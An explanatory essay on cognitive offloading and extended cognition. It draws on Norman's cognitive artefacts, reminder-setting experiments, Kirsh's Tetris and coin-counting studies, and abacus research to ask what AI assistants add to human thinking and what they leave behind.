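# Extended cognition and cognitive offloading with AI assistants: what counts as an external cognitive aid

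## Tools that help people think: three separate questions

People use things outside their heads to think. Someone who has to feed a household for a week might write a shopping list, add up prices on a calculator, or ask a chat assistant such as ChatGPT to plan the meals. These aids take over different parts of the job. The list holds items the shopper has already chosen. The calculator works out a sum the shopper has set, and the sum has one right answer. The chat assistant proposes the dishes, the quantities and the list itself, so it makes choices the shopper would otherwise have made, and those choices have no single right answer.

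All of these are external cognitive aids, meaning things outside the body that a person uses to do part of a mental task. The term leaves open whether the aid is part of the person's mind or only something the person uses, which philosophers have disagreed about since the late 1990s. Psychologists have studied the more practical questions of when people hand mental work to an outside aid and what happens to them when they do.

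An AI assistant is a product, built on a large language model, that answers requests or carries out tasks for a user. A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It produces an answer by predicting a likely next word or piece of a word, adding that to the passage, and repeating the step until the answer is complete. Two people who type the same request for a menu may therefore get different menus, and a menu can read well and still include the one thing a child is allergic to. People using a working calculator don't need to do that kind of checking. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (2026), a study of how people hand work to AI assistants, contrasts these products, which produce text, solutions and arguments, with older aids, which mostly stored or retrieved information.

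### How an aid changes the task

A cognitive artefact is a made object that stores, displays or operates on information for a user. Giardino (2025), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, traces the term to a 1991 definition by Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design. Under that definition, the artefact must serve as a representation. An external representation is a structure outside the head that stands for something, as a map stands for a city.

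An external aid can be very simple. In *The Power of Representation*, a chapter of *Things That Make Us Smart* (1993), Norman describes a man who explains a car accident to friends by pushing pencils and a paper clip around a table. The pencils stand for the cars and the clip for a dog. A friend can pick up a pencil and show what the driver should have done, without anyone having to hold the whole junction in mind.

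Some things that help people think, such as pencils, are not made for that purpose, and others are not made at all. Micronesian navigators treat the night sky as a compass with 32 points. Hutchins (1999), in an earlier encyclopedia entry also called *Cognitive Artifacts*, uses this example to show how blurred the edge of the category is. The stars are an external cognitive aid but not an artefact, whereas the list, the calculator and the chat assistant are all cognitive artefacts.

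According to Norman, a person performs better with a good artefact because it gives them a different task to do, while their unaided ability stays the same. Norman uses a game to show how much the form of a task matters. Two players take turns picking a digit from 1 to 9 that has not already been taken, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Player A takes 8, B takes 2, A takes 4, B takes 3, and A takes 5. What should B take now?

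This is surprisingly hard. B has to remember who holds what, try each pair of A's digits, subtract the pair from 15 and see whether the missing digit is still free. Now write the digits in a square:

```
4  3  8
9  5  1
2  7  6
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three digits does, so the game is noughts and crosses. A holds the 4 and the 5 on one diagonal, so B must take the 6 in the corner. The problem is the same and the player is no better at arithmetic, but the player can now look for lines instead of adding and remembering digits, and people are good at looking. Norman points out that the arithmetic version is easier for a computer program, so how much a representation helps depends on who or what uses it.

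In Norman's medical example, which has higher stakes, a man of 81 left hospital after a mild stroke with a list of six medicines and their doses, such as one tablet three times a day. He was intelligent and still working full time, but he could not keep track of which pills to take or which he had already taken. The psychologist Ruth Day saw that the list suited the doctor, who thinks about one medicine at a time, while the patient needed to know what to take at a given time of day. Day redrew the list as a grid, with medicines down the side and times of day across the top, so that a single column showed everything to take at lunch. In Day's experiments, people read the grid more accurately than the list, although their memory had not improved.

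Hutchins applies the same reasoning to the shopping list. A shopper with a written list is reading in the shop, which is a different skill from recall, so the list only seems to enlarge their memory. A calculator likewise only seems to amplify arithmetic. Hutchins adds that the skills people exercise when using an artefact tend to become highly developed, while the skills it displaces may waste away. This qualification matters a good deal for AI. Norman's point is about what happens during use, so it does not guarantee that a person's unaided ability will be the same after ten years.

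### Why people hand work over

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, gave psychologists their standard account of this behaviour. They define cognitive offloading as physical action that changes what information a person has to process, so that a task takes less mental work. Setting a phone reminder for an appointment is offloading, and so is tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture, which involves no tool. Work on AI tends to use a broader definition. For example, *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* (2026) describes offloading as delegating storage, search or computation to an outside resource. Both definitions cover the person who types a request for seven dinners.

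Risko and Gilbert asked what triggers offloading and how it affects people afterwards. Their answer centres on metacognition, a person's monitoring and control of their own thinking. Before writing something down, a person judges, often quickly, whether they would remember it anyway, and that judgement can be wrong.

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that test this idea with reminders. Participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box on a screen, in order, while remembering that some must go to a different side. They can either remember these exceptions unaided or set reminders by moving the special circles next to the correct side at the start, much as people leave a parcel by the front door so they remember to take it. People set more reminders when they had three exceptions to remember instead of one, and when the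 experimenter interrupted them with sums. This was sensible, because both conditions made unaided memory worse.

People who expected to forget also set more reminders, whether or not they were actually forgetful. In one experiment, confidence predicted reminder use even though its correlation with accuracy was almost zero (−0.01). An experiment that manipulated confidence directly strengthens the case that confidence itself affects reminder use. The experimenters gave some participants easy practice trials and others hard ones, and described the same level of performance to some as excellent and to others as leaving room for improvement. Easy practice and praise raised confidence without changing unaided accuracy, and participants relied less on reminders as they became more confident.

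A version with points shows how far such choices fall short of the best one. Suppose a participant remembers 55% of items unaided and 100% with reminders. If an item is worth 10 points from memory and 5 with a reminder, memory is the better choice because it earns 5.5 points per item on average. If an item with a reminder is worth 6 points, the reminder is better. Across several studies, participants chose reminders more often than this arithmetic justified. Low confidence explains only part of the excess, since even a group that the experimenters had made overconfident used too many reminders. Paying people for their performance reduced the bias but didn't remove it, which suggests that people also offload to avoid effort. Habit also plays a part, since participants whom the experimenters had first made to use one strategy tended to stay with it once they were free to choose.

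People can also offload too little. In one study, people aged 65 to 84 were overconfident about their memory and set only slightly more reminders than younger adults, and they still did worse on the task. So how much someone offloads is a poor guide to how much help they need. If the same holds for AI assistants, some people will ask for a week's menu that they could have planned well themselves, and others will struggle alone when they would have done better to ask.

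Using an aid can then change the judgement people rely on when they next decide whether to use one. The University of Cambridge's *Cognitive Offloading*, a commentary on Risko and Gilbert's review, describes two opposing findings. People who had looked facts up online came to believe they knew more than they did, and predicted better scores on later tests without the internet. But people who could go online only for questions they couldn't answer became more pessimistic about their future performance than people who had to leave such questions at "don't know".

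### Three questions about one aid

Arguments about whether AI is good or bad for thinking often run together three questions:

- Does the aid increase what the person can do?
- What is left when someone takes it away?
- Is it part of the person's cognition?

There are data on the first two questions for reminders. In one of the experiments that Gilbert and colleagues review, participants forgot about 45% of their intentions when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders. In another, earlier use of reminders made no difference to later unaided memory, at least in the short term. Gilbert and colleagues use this result to criticise people who predict long-term mental decline from short-term evidence. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who infers long-term safety from the same experiment.

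These results come from two different comparisons. Comparing a person's performance with and without an aid shows whether the aid increases what they can do. Comparing their unaided performance before and after a period of use shows how using the aid has changed what they can do without it. Why the gain from having an aid can be so large is a separate question, which the cognitive scientist David Kirsh has addressed in detail.

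A calculator shows why both comparisons are necessary. Suppose a bookkeeper gets 90 sums in 100 right by hand and 99 with a calculator, uses the calculator for a year, and then breaks it. If the bookkeeper's score returns to 90, the calculator provided a temporary extension, which is added capacity that lasts only while the aid is in use. If the score falls to 80, there is also a residual change, which is a difference in the person that remains after the aid is gone. A residual change can also be an improvement. The score could be 94 if a year of seeing correct answers had taught the bookkeeper to notice wrong ones. In all three cases the bookkeeper does worse than 99 without the calculator. That drop is functional dependence, which means doing worse because a useful resource is missing, whether or not the person has changed. People who say they would be lost without their calculator or AI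 assistant are reporting functional dependence, which does not show whether their own abilities have declined.

What remains also depends on the ability being tested. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from the basic cognitive abilities that many skills draw on, such as working memory and selective attention. Skills need practice, so offloading that practice puts them at risk. Basic abilities barely respond even to training designed to improve them. Cash and colleagues take this as a reason to expect that offloading will not harm them much, but leave open what decades of use, or use from early childhood, might do. On this view, a bookkeeper could become slow at long division but still hold a telephone number in mind as well as before.

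We can't determine from a score whether the calculator is part of the bookkeeper's cognition. Extended cognition is the view that some outside resources are literally parts of a person's cognitive processes. Embedded cognition is the rival view that thinking relies heavily on outside resources but happens in the organism. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, compare this to the difference between a car's motor, which is part of what makes it a car, and its fuel, which it needs to run. The modern dispute goes back to a 1998 argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about a man who relies on a notebook in place of memory.

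Both sides agree that calculators help people think, but they disagree about whether a calculator can become part of the mind. Newen and Gallagher treat pen, paper and calculator as supports when they make ordinary sums easier. But most people cannot work out the logarithm of a large number without a calculator, and in that case, they write, the device extends the person's mind for that ability. Dror and Harnad (2008), in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, also say that people think "faster and further" with calculators, books and computers. But they hold that only mental states, by which they mean felt ones, are cognitive. Because a calculator feels nothing, they consider it a tool that extends thinking as a telescope extends sight. In their view, only the points at which it meets the user's senses and fingers belong to the user's cognitive state.

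A lasting effect on a person doesn't make something part of that person's mind either. A good teacher can change a pupil for life, but hardly anyone concludes that the teacher was part of the pupil's mind. Newen and Gallagher report that the dispute will stay unresolved until the parties agree on some of its central concepts. The hardest of these is the difference between being part of a thought process and being only one of its causes.

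## Tetris players and coin counters: acting on the world to save mental work

Most people turn an upside-down photograph the right way up to recognise a face in it, which is easier than rotating the image in their heads. David Kirsh's account of external aids starts from small acts like this. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, looked for them in Tetris, a video game so fast that any wasted movement should hurt the player's performance.

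In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time down a screen 10 squares wide and 30 high. The player can shift a shape left or right, turn it 90 degrees or drop it to the bottom. Filled rows disappear and earn points. Shapes fall one square every 200 milliseconds at first and every 100 milliseconds at top speed.

Kirsh and Maglio recorded the timing of every keypress and the state of the board. They also tested some players on rotating shapes mentally, and wrote a program that followed standard theories of how people play: identify the shape, choose a place for it, work out the moves, then make them. The 1994 paper doesn't give the number of players, but an earlier report on the project, *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1992), drew on more than 30 people playing six games.

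### Why players turn pieces more than they need to

A player who decides where to put a piece before moving it should need few rotations. An L-shaped piece has four orientations and arrives in a random one. Because the key turned pieces in only one direction, the L should need zero to three presses, or 1.5 on average. Players pressed the key more often than this kind of calculation predicts. They also started rotating early, usually 400 to 600 milliseconds after a piece appeared and occasionally within 100 milliseconds, before the whole piece was on the screen.

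Kirsh and Maglio's explanation is that seeing a turned piece is quicker than imagining one. Turning a piece on the screen took as little as 100 milliseconds, and they estimated that turning it mentally took 800 to 1,200. The mental estimate is shaky because it comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes were identical or mirror images, and it seems to include the time they spent looking at the shapes and pressing a button. The extra time people take as the angle grows is a better measure of the rotation itself. The pilot's graph runs only from 0.6 to 1.3 seconds between no turn and a half turn, so a quarter turn probably added 350 milliseconds at most. Since Kirsh and Maglio allow about 200 milliseconds for choosing the rotate key, the physical turn may not have been much faster. But it still spares the player from holding an imagined shape in mind while comparing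 it with the gaps below.

They call a turn made for this purpose an epistemic action, meaning a physical action whose main function is to improve thinking. It can reduce how much a person has to remember, how many mental steps they take, or how likely they are to make an error. A pragmatic action mainly brings the person physically closer to a goal. Leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder is epistemic, while putting it in the lock is pragmatic. A single keypress can be both, since a turn that helps a player recognise a piece may also leave it the right way round for landing.

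Some moves are easier to classify. In about 1% of drops, the player first moved the piece to the side wall and back. This takes the piece away from its target, so it makes no sense as a pragmatic move, but it lets the player count columns from the wall. Players did this before long drops, when a mistake was most likely. They normally dropped pieces from 13 to 16 squares up, but the average was 19 to 20 after they had moved the piece to the wall.

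The very early turns also look purposeful. Pieces emerged from the top of the screen row by row, so some of them looked alike for a moment. Turning a piece exposed its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players did this more often when they couldn't identify the piece from its visible part or its column. If they had just been tapping the key out of habit, they would have done so equally often with pieces they could already identify.

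### One rotation, step by step

Suppose an L-shaped piece has just come fully into view. The player takes in its shape, picks out a gap that might suit it and compares the two, all mentally. If the piece doesn't fit, the player needs to know how it would look after a quarter turn. The player presses the rotate key, and the game calculates where the four squares go and draws them. The player compares the new picture with the gap and either moves the piece there or presses again.

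The computer turns the shape, and the player does everything else, including remembering the best place so far and deciding when to stop looking. Kirsh (1995), in *The Intelligent Use of Space*, stresses that the shape still has to be turned, but that this step has moved from the player to the world. Clark and Chalmers later used Tetris to argue for extended cognition, but the player and computer divide the work in the same way whether or not the screen counts as part of the player's mind.

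Rotating a piece on screen helps only if the player sees the result when it is needed. Kirsh compares this to just-in-time stock control, in which parts reach a factory as the workers need them. He found a burst of rotations about 800 to 1,000 milliseconds after a piece appeared, when players were working out where to put it. Seeing the same view of the piece a few hundred milliseconds later would have been useless. The key also has to have the same effect every time, because a player who had to check whether the game had turned the piece correctly would lose the time saved.

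### Could the extra turns be mistakes?

Extra turns might instead be accidental, or the player might have changed their mind. Kirsh and Maglio thought the second explanation unlikely, because a player who turns a piece too far has to press up to three more times to bring it round again. They argued that good players would wait rather than keep acting on bad guesses.

In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh followed two beginners through about 20 hours of practice each. They counted a rotation as extra if it was not on the shortest route to the piece's final position. For the player they describe in detail, the share of pieces with extra rotations rose from 4% to 5% and then 7%, even as he got faster. If these rotations were slips, they should have become rarer with practice. He wasn't confusing mirror-image pieces either, since extra rotations were no more common when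 the mirror image would have fitted. Maglio and Kirsh also argue that slips should affect all shapes equally, whereas extra rotations were concentrated on a few. That is less convincing, because a shape that needs more keypresses gives more chances to slip. These results also describe only one player, who made no extra rotations with 93% of pieces even at his most skilled.

The main challenge comes from Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*. They collected 173 games from 59 players, mostly at tournaments held at a fan convention, and wrote rules to identify possible epistemic actions, such as moving a piece to the wall and back or turning it past all its orientations. Under the more lenient rules, these actions were more common among middling players than among weaker ones, but much rarer among the best. One player, who scored over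 a million points in a single game of 1,281 pieces, turned only one piece too far and only five in both directions.

Destefano and colleagues had expected a decline, because practice speeds up mental work and leaves less to gain from outside help. They estimate that after 20 hours Maglio and Kirsh's players would still have been well below expert level, so a rise followed by a fall could fit both sets of data. But they point out that changes of plan could produce the same curve, since players often head for a decent spot and then notice a better one.

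Their rules probably miss some epistemic actions too. They count a rotation only if the piece returns to an orientation it has already been in, so they would not count the rotations of a player who turned an L through three new positions, studied each and left it in the last. Their version of the game also showed each piece whole from the start, so players never had to turn a piece early to uncover hidden squares. They say such turns are really pragmatic, because no amount of thinking could reveal those squares. This seems to me mostly a dispute about terminology, since the player is still turning the piece to find something out.

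Maglio, Wenger and Copeland (2003), in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, tested whether an extra view of a piece helps. Fifteen students watched a rapid series of pieces and judged whether the last one would fit a board. They took 673 milliseconds on average without a useful preview and 528 with one. Whether the benefit would outweigh the extra keypresses needed to turn a piece depends on the measure. Maglio and colleagues compared percentages and found that a preview raised the rate at which people completed the judgement by about 38%, more than the percentage that two keypresses would add to the length of a trial. In absolute time, the preview saved 145 milliseconds, while two keypresses at the average pace of the 1994 games take about 500. The computer supplied the previews, so the experiment shows that extra views help people decide, but not that players turn pieces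 to get them.

The studies suggest that players probably do sometimes turn pieces in order to think, especially while they are still improving. They give little support to the idea that this is a sign of expertise.

### Counting coins with and without hands

Coin counting is slower than Tetris, and people can say afterwards what they were doing. In *Complementary strategies*, Kirsh (1995) showed five people pictures of 21 to 31 American coins, worth 25, 10 or 5 cents each, and asked for their total value. Each person added up 30 pictures while keeping their hands still and 30 while free to point or count on their fingers. They took 18.7 seconds on average and got 42% of the totals wrong when they could use their hands, compared with 22.5 seconds and 68% when they couldn't.

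This was a small pilot. Kirsh gives the probability of such differences arising by chance as below 0.4 in one place and below 0.04 in another. The 0.4 is probably a misprint, because only 0.04 would normally count as significant.

The participant who improved most, SR, counted the 25-cent coins first. If they came to an awkward sum such as $2.75, he borrowed a 5-cent coin to make $2.80, which made it easier to add the 10-cent coins. He then had to avoid counting the borrowed coin again, and when he couldn't use his hands, he often forgot which one it was. When he could use them, he put his thumb on it. His errors fell by 60%. Another participant, JD, kept track of the dollars on her fingers so that she only had to say the cents to herself.

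Kirsh calls this a complementary strategy, which is any organising activity that uses something external to reduce mental work. It is complementary because the external actions fit around a mental method. Participants tried different ways of counting early on, settled on one, and usually kept it when the rule about hands changed. SR's thumb was useful only because his method involved borrowing a coin.

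Kirsh's participants could not move the coins. In *Interactive Coin Addition*, Neth and Payne showed 60 students British coins on a computer screen and let half the students drag the coins with a mouse. Some students started with scattered coins, and others started with the layout an earlier participant had left. Each student continued until they had 24 correct totals.

| Starting layout | Could move coins | Could only look |
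|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 5.3 errors, 29.4 seconds per correct total | 11.3 errors, 25.2 seconds |
| Left by another participant | 4.9 errors, 19.1 seconds | 6.2 errors, 19.2 seconds |

When people could move scattered coins, they made about half as many counting errors but were no faster. They mostly used the mouse to group coins by value or into round sums, and other people who were given the grouped coins did well without moving any. So the benefit came mainly from the layout, and it didn't matter much who had made it. The people given grouped coins were also faster, but their times don't include the time someone else spent sorting.

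### Arranging things to make thinking easier

In *The Intelligent Use of Space*, Kirsh extends the idea to kitchens, workshops and shops, where people arrange objects to simplify choice, perception or computation. A cook who washes vegetables by the sink and cuts them at a chopping board has fewer choices to make, because a tomato's location shows what to do with it next. Jigsaw players make perception easier by sorting pieces into piles of similar colour or shape. This narrows the search and makes small differences stand out among otherwise similar pieces.

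As an example of saving computation, Kirsh retells the story of a dieter whose daily allowance of cottage cheese was two-thirds of a cup, and who had to serve three-quarters of that. The man measured out two-thirds of a cup, patted it into a circle, cut a cross through it and removed one quarter. He got the right amount, half a cup, without multiplying fractions.

These examples come from videos, everyday observation and other people's research. They are better evidence that people arrange things in these ways than of how much it helps. Kirsh doubts that anyone can meaningfully measure the mental work saved, since people have different methods and shortcuts.

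The Tetris player, SR and the dieter all control each step, see its result at once and can stop at any time, so their mistakes are easy to correct. A Tetris player who turns a piece too far needs at most about three-quarters of a second to bring it round again, at the average pace of the 1994 games. Neth and Payne's students who inherited a layout had no control over how someone else had sorted the coins, but they could see every coin and check whether any was in the wrong pile.

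## Drawing a triangle: how external representations add capacity

People think with existing objects, such as Tetris pieces and coins, but they also make new things to think with. Kirsh (2010), in *Thinking with external representations*, asks why. His first example is a sentence stating that in any right-angled triangle, the median is half as long as the hypotenuse. The hypotenuse is the longest side, opposite the right angle, and the median is the line from the right angle to the midpoint of the hypotenuse.

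Some people with a good imagination and some knowledge of geometry can make sense of this in their heads. Most people sketch a triangle, though hardly anyone would draw something to understand "The soup is boiling over". In principle, a reader could work out everything in the sketch from the original sentence, because Kirsh assumes that there is nobody to ask and no tool that produces new answers.

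Drawing helps partly because people draw one line at a time. They have to choose lengths for the short sides, which gives them a particular hypotenuse to cut in half. The picture can also help people see what to do next. In a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 centimetres, the median to the hypotenuse is 2.5 centimetres long. Adding two lines turns the triangle into a rectangle, with the hypotenuse as one diagonal and the median as half of the other. The diagonals of a rectangle are equally long and cross at their midpoints, so the median must be half the hypotenuse, whatever the lengths of the sides. Kirsh doesn't give this proof, but most people would find it much more easily on paper than in their heads.

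A drawing can also mislead. If the two short sides are equal, the median cuts the right angle in half, which it doesn't do in any other right-angled triangle. Kirsh acknowledges that a sketch is less general than the sentence, but he thinks having to choose a shape helps because it makes people ask whether the choice matters. Someone who doesn't ask may mistake a feature of one drawing for a rule.

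### What a step of thinking costs

Kirsh's basic explanation is that people do each step of their thinking wherever it is cheapest. The cost structure of a task is what each mental or external operation costs in time, effort and error. Kirsh distinguishes three costs:

- inner operations, such as picturing a triangle and keeping the picture steady
- outer operations, such as drawing and measuring lines
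- coordination, such as matching the word "median" to a line on the page and deciding when to draw, look or think

On this account, a sketch is worth making when drawing it and coordinating with it take less effort than doing the same work mentally. Understanding that the soup is boiling over takes almost no effort, so no sketch could be worth making.

People put visible effort into coordinating instructions with the things in front of them, beyond the work of the task itself. In pilot studies, Kirsh and his colleagues watched people fold origami from printed instructions. The folders turned the paper to match the sheet, pointed at part of a diagram and then looked for the same part of the paper, and muttered to themselves. Inexperienced cooks similarly keep their place in a recipe with a finger.

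Kirsh then sets coordination aside to focus on what people gain from the representation itself. He doesn't measure any of the three kinds of effort, which makes the explanation hard to test, because whether or not someone draws a triangle, we can say they chose the easier option. People also misjudge the effort involved, as did the participants who set too many reminders in the experiments that Gilbert and colleagues reviewed. So people probably do a step of thinking where they expect it to be easiest, or where they are used to doing it.

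### A dancer, a jigsaw and a page of music

Kirsh thinks external representations not only save mental effort but also let people do things they can't do in their heads. In his abstract, he says there are seven benefits but lists eight, the number he gave in an earlier version, *Interaction, External Representation and Sense Making* (Kirsh, 2009). The philosopher John Danaher, discussing the paper in a 2016 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, couldn't find seven either. He counted one main benefit, reduced mental effort, and four others. The abstract's list includes coordination and reduced effort, while the body of the paper has seven sections on other benefits, some of which overlap.

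External representations let several people refer to the same thing. The choreographer William Forsythe made a video to explain torsion, or twisting, in dance. As he named points on his body, his colleagues marked them on the picture and joined them with lines to build up a three-dimensional shape like a pyramid with its top cut off. Viewers could then ask which movements kept the top of the shape parallel to its base. Most people need to see the shape drawn. A trained dancer might imagine it without the lines, but would have to keep track of eight corners on a moving body.

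People can also rearrange external things. Kirsh shows six jigsaw pieces and asks whether they would make a particular picture. Anyone with the real pieces could try to fit them together, but a reader who only sees them on the page has to imagine each move. This gets harder as the puzzle grows, because imagining where the twenty-first piece goes can make a person lose track of the other twenty. Real pieces stay where they were put, although moving them destroys the previous arrangement unless someone has recorded it. Sometimes there is no need to assemble the pieces at all. The answer to Kirsh's puzzle is no, and in the 2009 version he mentions a simple test that can show this.

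Because an architect's model persists unchanged, people can walk round it, measure it and view it from angles the architect never considered. Kirsh cites a 1985 experiment by Chambers and Reisberg as evidence that such discoveries are harder to make with mental images. People who memorised an ambiguous figure without noticing its second meaning were unlikely to find that meaning in their mental image. When people look at an ambiguous drawing, their eye movements usually lead them to the second meaning.

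Kirsh makes the stronger claim that models enforce consistency. Two parts that contradict each other can't both exist in the same physical object, so building the object proves that it is possible. The proof applies only to the object itself, so a cardboard tower that stands up doesn't prove that a concrete one would. Not all external representations enforce consistency, either. Kirsh counts paper sketches as two-dimensional models, but artists can draw staircases that nobody could build, and a writer can contradict on page ten what they wrote on page two.

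Restating something can make its content more explicit. The fourth root of 28,561 plus the square root of 2209 is hard to work out until someone rewrites it as 13 + 47, which is the same sum. Kirsh's other example is the equation x² + 6x = 7. Because (x + 3)² equals x² + 6x + 9, a person can replace the left side with (x + 3)² − 9. That gives (x + 3)² = 16, so x is 1 or −7. Finding this substitution takes insight, but a person who writes down each new version doesn't have to remember the earlier ones.

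Some content also has a natural form that exists only outside the head. Few people can imagine a piece of music as it really sounds, so the best way to understand it is usually to play it or listen to it. Written music leaves out much of what a listener hears, but notes that a listener hears minutes apart are on the page at the same time, so a composer can compare the opening with the ending. Kirsh discusses this advantage under the heading of multiple representations. Someone who alternates between listening and reading may notice patterns that they would miss in either form alone.

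Kirsh's last benefit, construction, combines several of the others. People who build something step by step run into its constraints, as the person drawing the triangle did when choosing its sides.

These examples make a good case that external representations help in several different ways, but they don't show how much or how often each one helps. Experiments such as Neth and Payne's coin study are more useful for that.

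### Why Kirsh puts computation above storage

A sketch saves people from having to remember a triangle, but Kirsh thinks most of its value comes from its other benefits. He writes that outside storage "may be less important" as a source of cognitive power than outside computation, by which he means changing external things in ways that help to solve a problem.

Kirsh's first reason is that stored information still takes effort to use, because a person has to find it, recognise it and turn it into a usable form. A telephone number somewhere on a crowded desk may be harder to retrieve than one in memory. In the 2009 version, Kirsh wrote that external things often take more effort to grasp than internal ones, but in 2010 he only asked whether anyone really knows. His second reason is that people can copy, rearrange, measure and share external representations. A list of jigsaw pieces stores information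 about the puzzle, but a person has to move the pieces to solve it.

This may be true of problem solving, but storage alone can make a large difference, as it did in the reminder experiments. Computation outside the head also depends on storage, because people can rearrange pieces only if the pieces stay where they are put.

Kirsh's idea of outside computation covers two different ways of working. Someone who finds the square root of 2209 with pencil and paper carries out every step and uses the paper to hold the results. Someone with a calculator presses a few keys, and the machine carries out the steps. Both get 47, but only the person using pencil and paper has practised finding a square root.

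### Are some thoughts impossible without outside help?

Kirsh's most ambitious claim is that people can't do all of their thinking in their heads, however clever or practised they are. He admits this is difficult to prove. Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers mentally, but some can multiply much larger ones. Some chess masters play almost as well blindfolded as when they can see the board. The inventor Nikola Tesla said that he ran machines in his head for weeks to find out which parts would wear out. If even one person can solve a problem mentally, a human brain can solve it, and everyone else uses pencil and paper because it's easier. Kirsh accepts that many of the benefits he describes may come only from making thinking easier in this way.

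Kirsh wants to show that some kinds of operation are impossible in the head. A simpler argument would show only that some problems are too big to solve there. Brain capacity and lifespan are limited, so some jigsaw must be too big for anyone to solve mentally, but people working outside the head can always use another table or sheet of paper.

One of Kirsh's examples uses two pictures of random dots that are identical except that one has been rotated by 4 degrees. People can't usually see the connection when the pictures are side by side, but it is obvious when one is laid on top of the other. Kirsh argues that mental images aren't vivid or precise enough for people to do this in their heads. He adds that even someone with an unusual ability to do it would fail if there were enough dots, which is another argument from size. But the overlay isn't strictly necessary, because someone who knew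 the position of every dot could calculate where a 4-degree rotation would move it. That would be extremely slow, so the advantage of the overlay is that it takes much less work.

His main argument draws on the mathematician John von Neumann, who suggested in 1948 that some natural processes might have no description simpler than the process itself. It has three steps:

1. For some processes, nobody can calculate the result directly from the starting point. The only way to find out what happens is to run the process, or something physically like it.
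2. Some of these processes depend on friction, balance or other physical interactions that a brain can't reliably simulate.
3. So people who want to think about the results need something outside their heads to produce them.

Kirsh illustrates this with an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, which he points out can reach a later position only by passing through the earlier ones. But an orrery is a poor example of a process with no shortcut. Gears turn its planets at fixed rates, so anyone who knows the rates can calculate a later position directly. If Mars takes 1.88 Earth orbits to go round once, it will have gone round about 5.3 times after ten Earth orbits. Real planets also affect one another's orbits, but clockwork doesn't reproduce that.

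Protein folding, which Kirsh takes from the neuroscientist David Marr, seemed a stronger example of a process with no shortcut in 2010 than it does now. A protein is a long chain of molecules that folds into a particular shape, and so many forces act on it that Marr doubted any simplified theory would work. Ten years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the final shapes of many proteins without simulating how they fold, by learning from known protein shapes. So a process that seems to have no shortcut may have one that nobody has found yet. But AlphaFold runs on computers, so it doesn't show that people could manage without outside help.

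Even if some processes have no shortcut, they could still happen inside the head unless a brain can't simulate them. That is the second step of Kirsh's argument, and he mostly asserts it. Danaher finds the argument plausible but says he isn't expert enough in the mathematics of complex systems to question it.

Even if the argument worked, it might not show that using external objects is part of thinking. People can't know the temperature of a liquid without measuring it, but hardly anyone would conclude that the thermometer is thinking. Likewise, an orrery may give people a fact they couldn't have found any other way, and they may then do all their thinking about it in their heads. Kirsh calls interaction with physical things a necessary part of thinking, which goes further than saying that people need such things to find something out. Elsewhere he more cautiously writes that much cognition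 can be understood as external activity, and suggests that readers who find this too favourable to extended cognition substitute "managing external activity".

The weaknesses of the argument matter less for AI than they might seem to. In a footnote, Kirsh says that software agents can change what people can do so much that the difference is one of kind, but only in practice. He says that only physical models, such as the orrery, might do what brains can't do in principle. So the claim that computers add capacity doesn't depend on whether some extraordinary person could have done the same work mentally.

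### What people keep from a tool

Kirsh notes that people who use external aids can learn to do without them. In a footnote, he describes the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that people first learn to think through outward, social activity and later do the same things inwardly. On this view, children can do sums in their heads because they have done them out in the world, and people think in words because they have spoken aloud. Kirsh raises this while considering the objection that people need the outside world only while they are learning. He rejects that conclusion but doesn't dispute that people can learn in this way.

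He raises the other possibility when he discusses calculation. He says that most young people can no longer do much arithmetic in their heads, because tools have changed how much effort it takes, and that "people adapt by becoming dependent on those tools". He cites no evidence for this. It is also unclear whether he means that people lose the skill or that they never learn it, as may happen to someone who has always used a calculator.

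Kirsh doesn't explain why people would learn from one tool and depend on another. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre, suggested an answer in a 2016 essay for Nautilus. He divides cognitive artefacts into two types. People who practise enough with a complementary artefact, such as an abacus, a slide rule or a map, can put it away and use a mental version. People perform better with a competitive artefact, such as a calculator or satellite navigation, but once it is gone they are "no better than when" they started. Krakauer compares the first type to teachers and the second to serfs. Kirsh uses "complementary" differently, and counts a thumb on a coin as part of a complementary strategy whether or not the person learns anything from it.

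In another article for the IEET, Danaher explained the difference more precisely, writing that an abacus shows its user the method, whereas a calculator hides it. To add 6 to 7 on a Japanese abacus, the user moves one bead in the tens column and takes 4 away from the 7, which leaves 3 in the units column and makes 13. The user makes every move, so there is a procedure to remember. Someone who types 1,237 × 456 into a calculator sees 564,072 but not how the machine calculated it. Danaher also widens Krakauer's definition of a competitive artefact. Krakauer says that it provides only a temporary extension, and Danaher adds that people who lose it may be worse off than they were before using it.

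### How well the abacus fits the theory

Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, tested whether ordinary schoolchildren could learn to calculate with an imaginary abacus. They randomly assigned 204 children aged 5 to 7, at a school for low-income families in India, to two groups. For three years, one group had three hours of abacus lessons a week, first with a real abacus and then increasingly with an imaginary one. The other group spent the same time on extra conventional mathematics.

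At the end, the abacus group scored 0.6 standard deviations higher on an arithmetic test, which would put the average child in that group ahead of about 73% of the others. But despite random assignment, the abacus group had also done better on this test before the lessons began. Barner and colleagues' statistics imply a head start of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the abacus may have added much less than 0.6. When the researchers tracked each child's progress to allow for this, the abacus group still improved faster. The lessons had no lasting effect on basic abilities such as working memory, which fits Cash and colleagues' distinction between skills and basic abilities.

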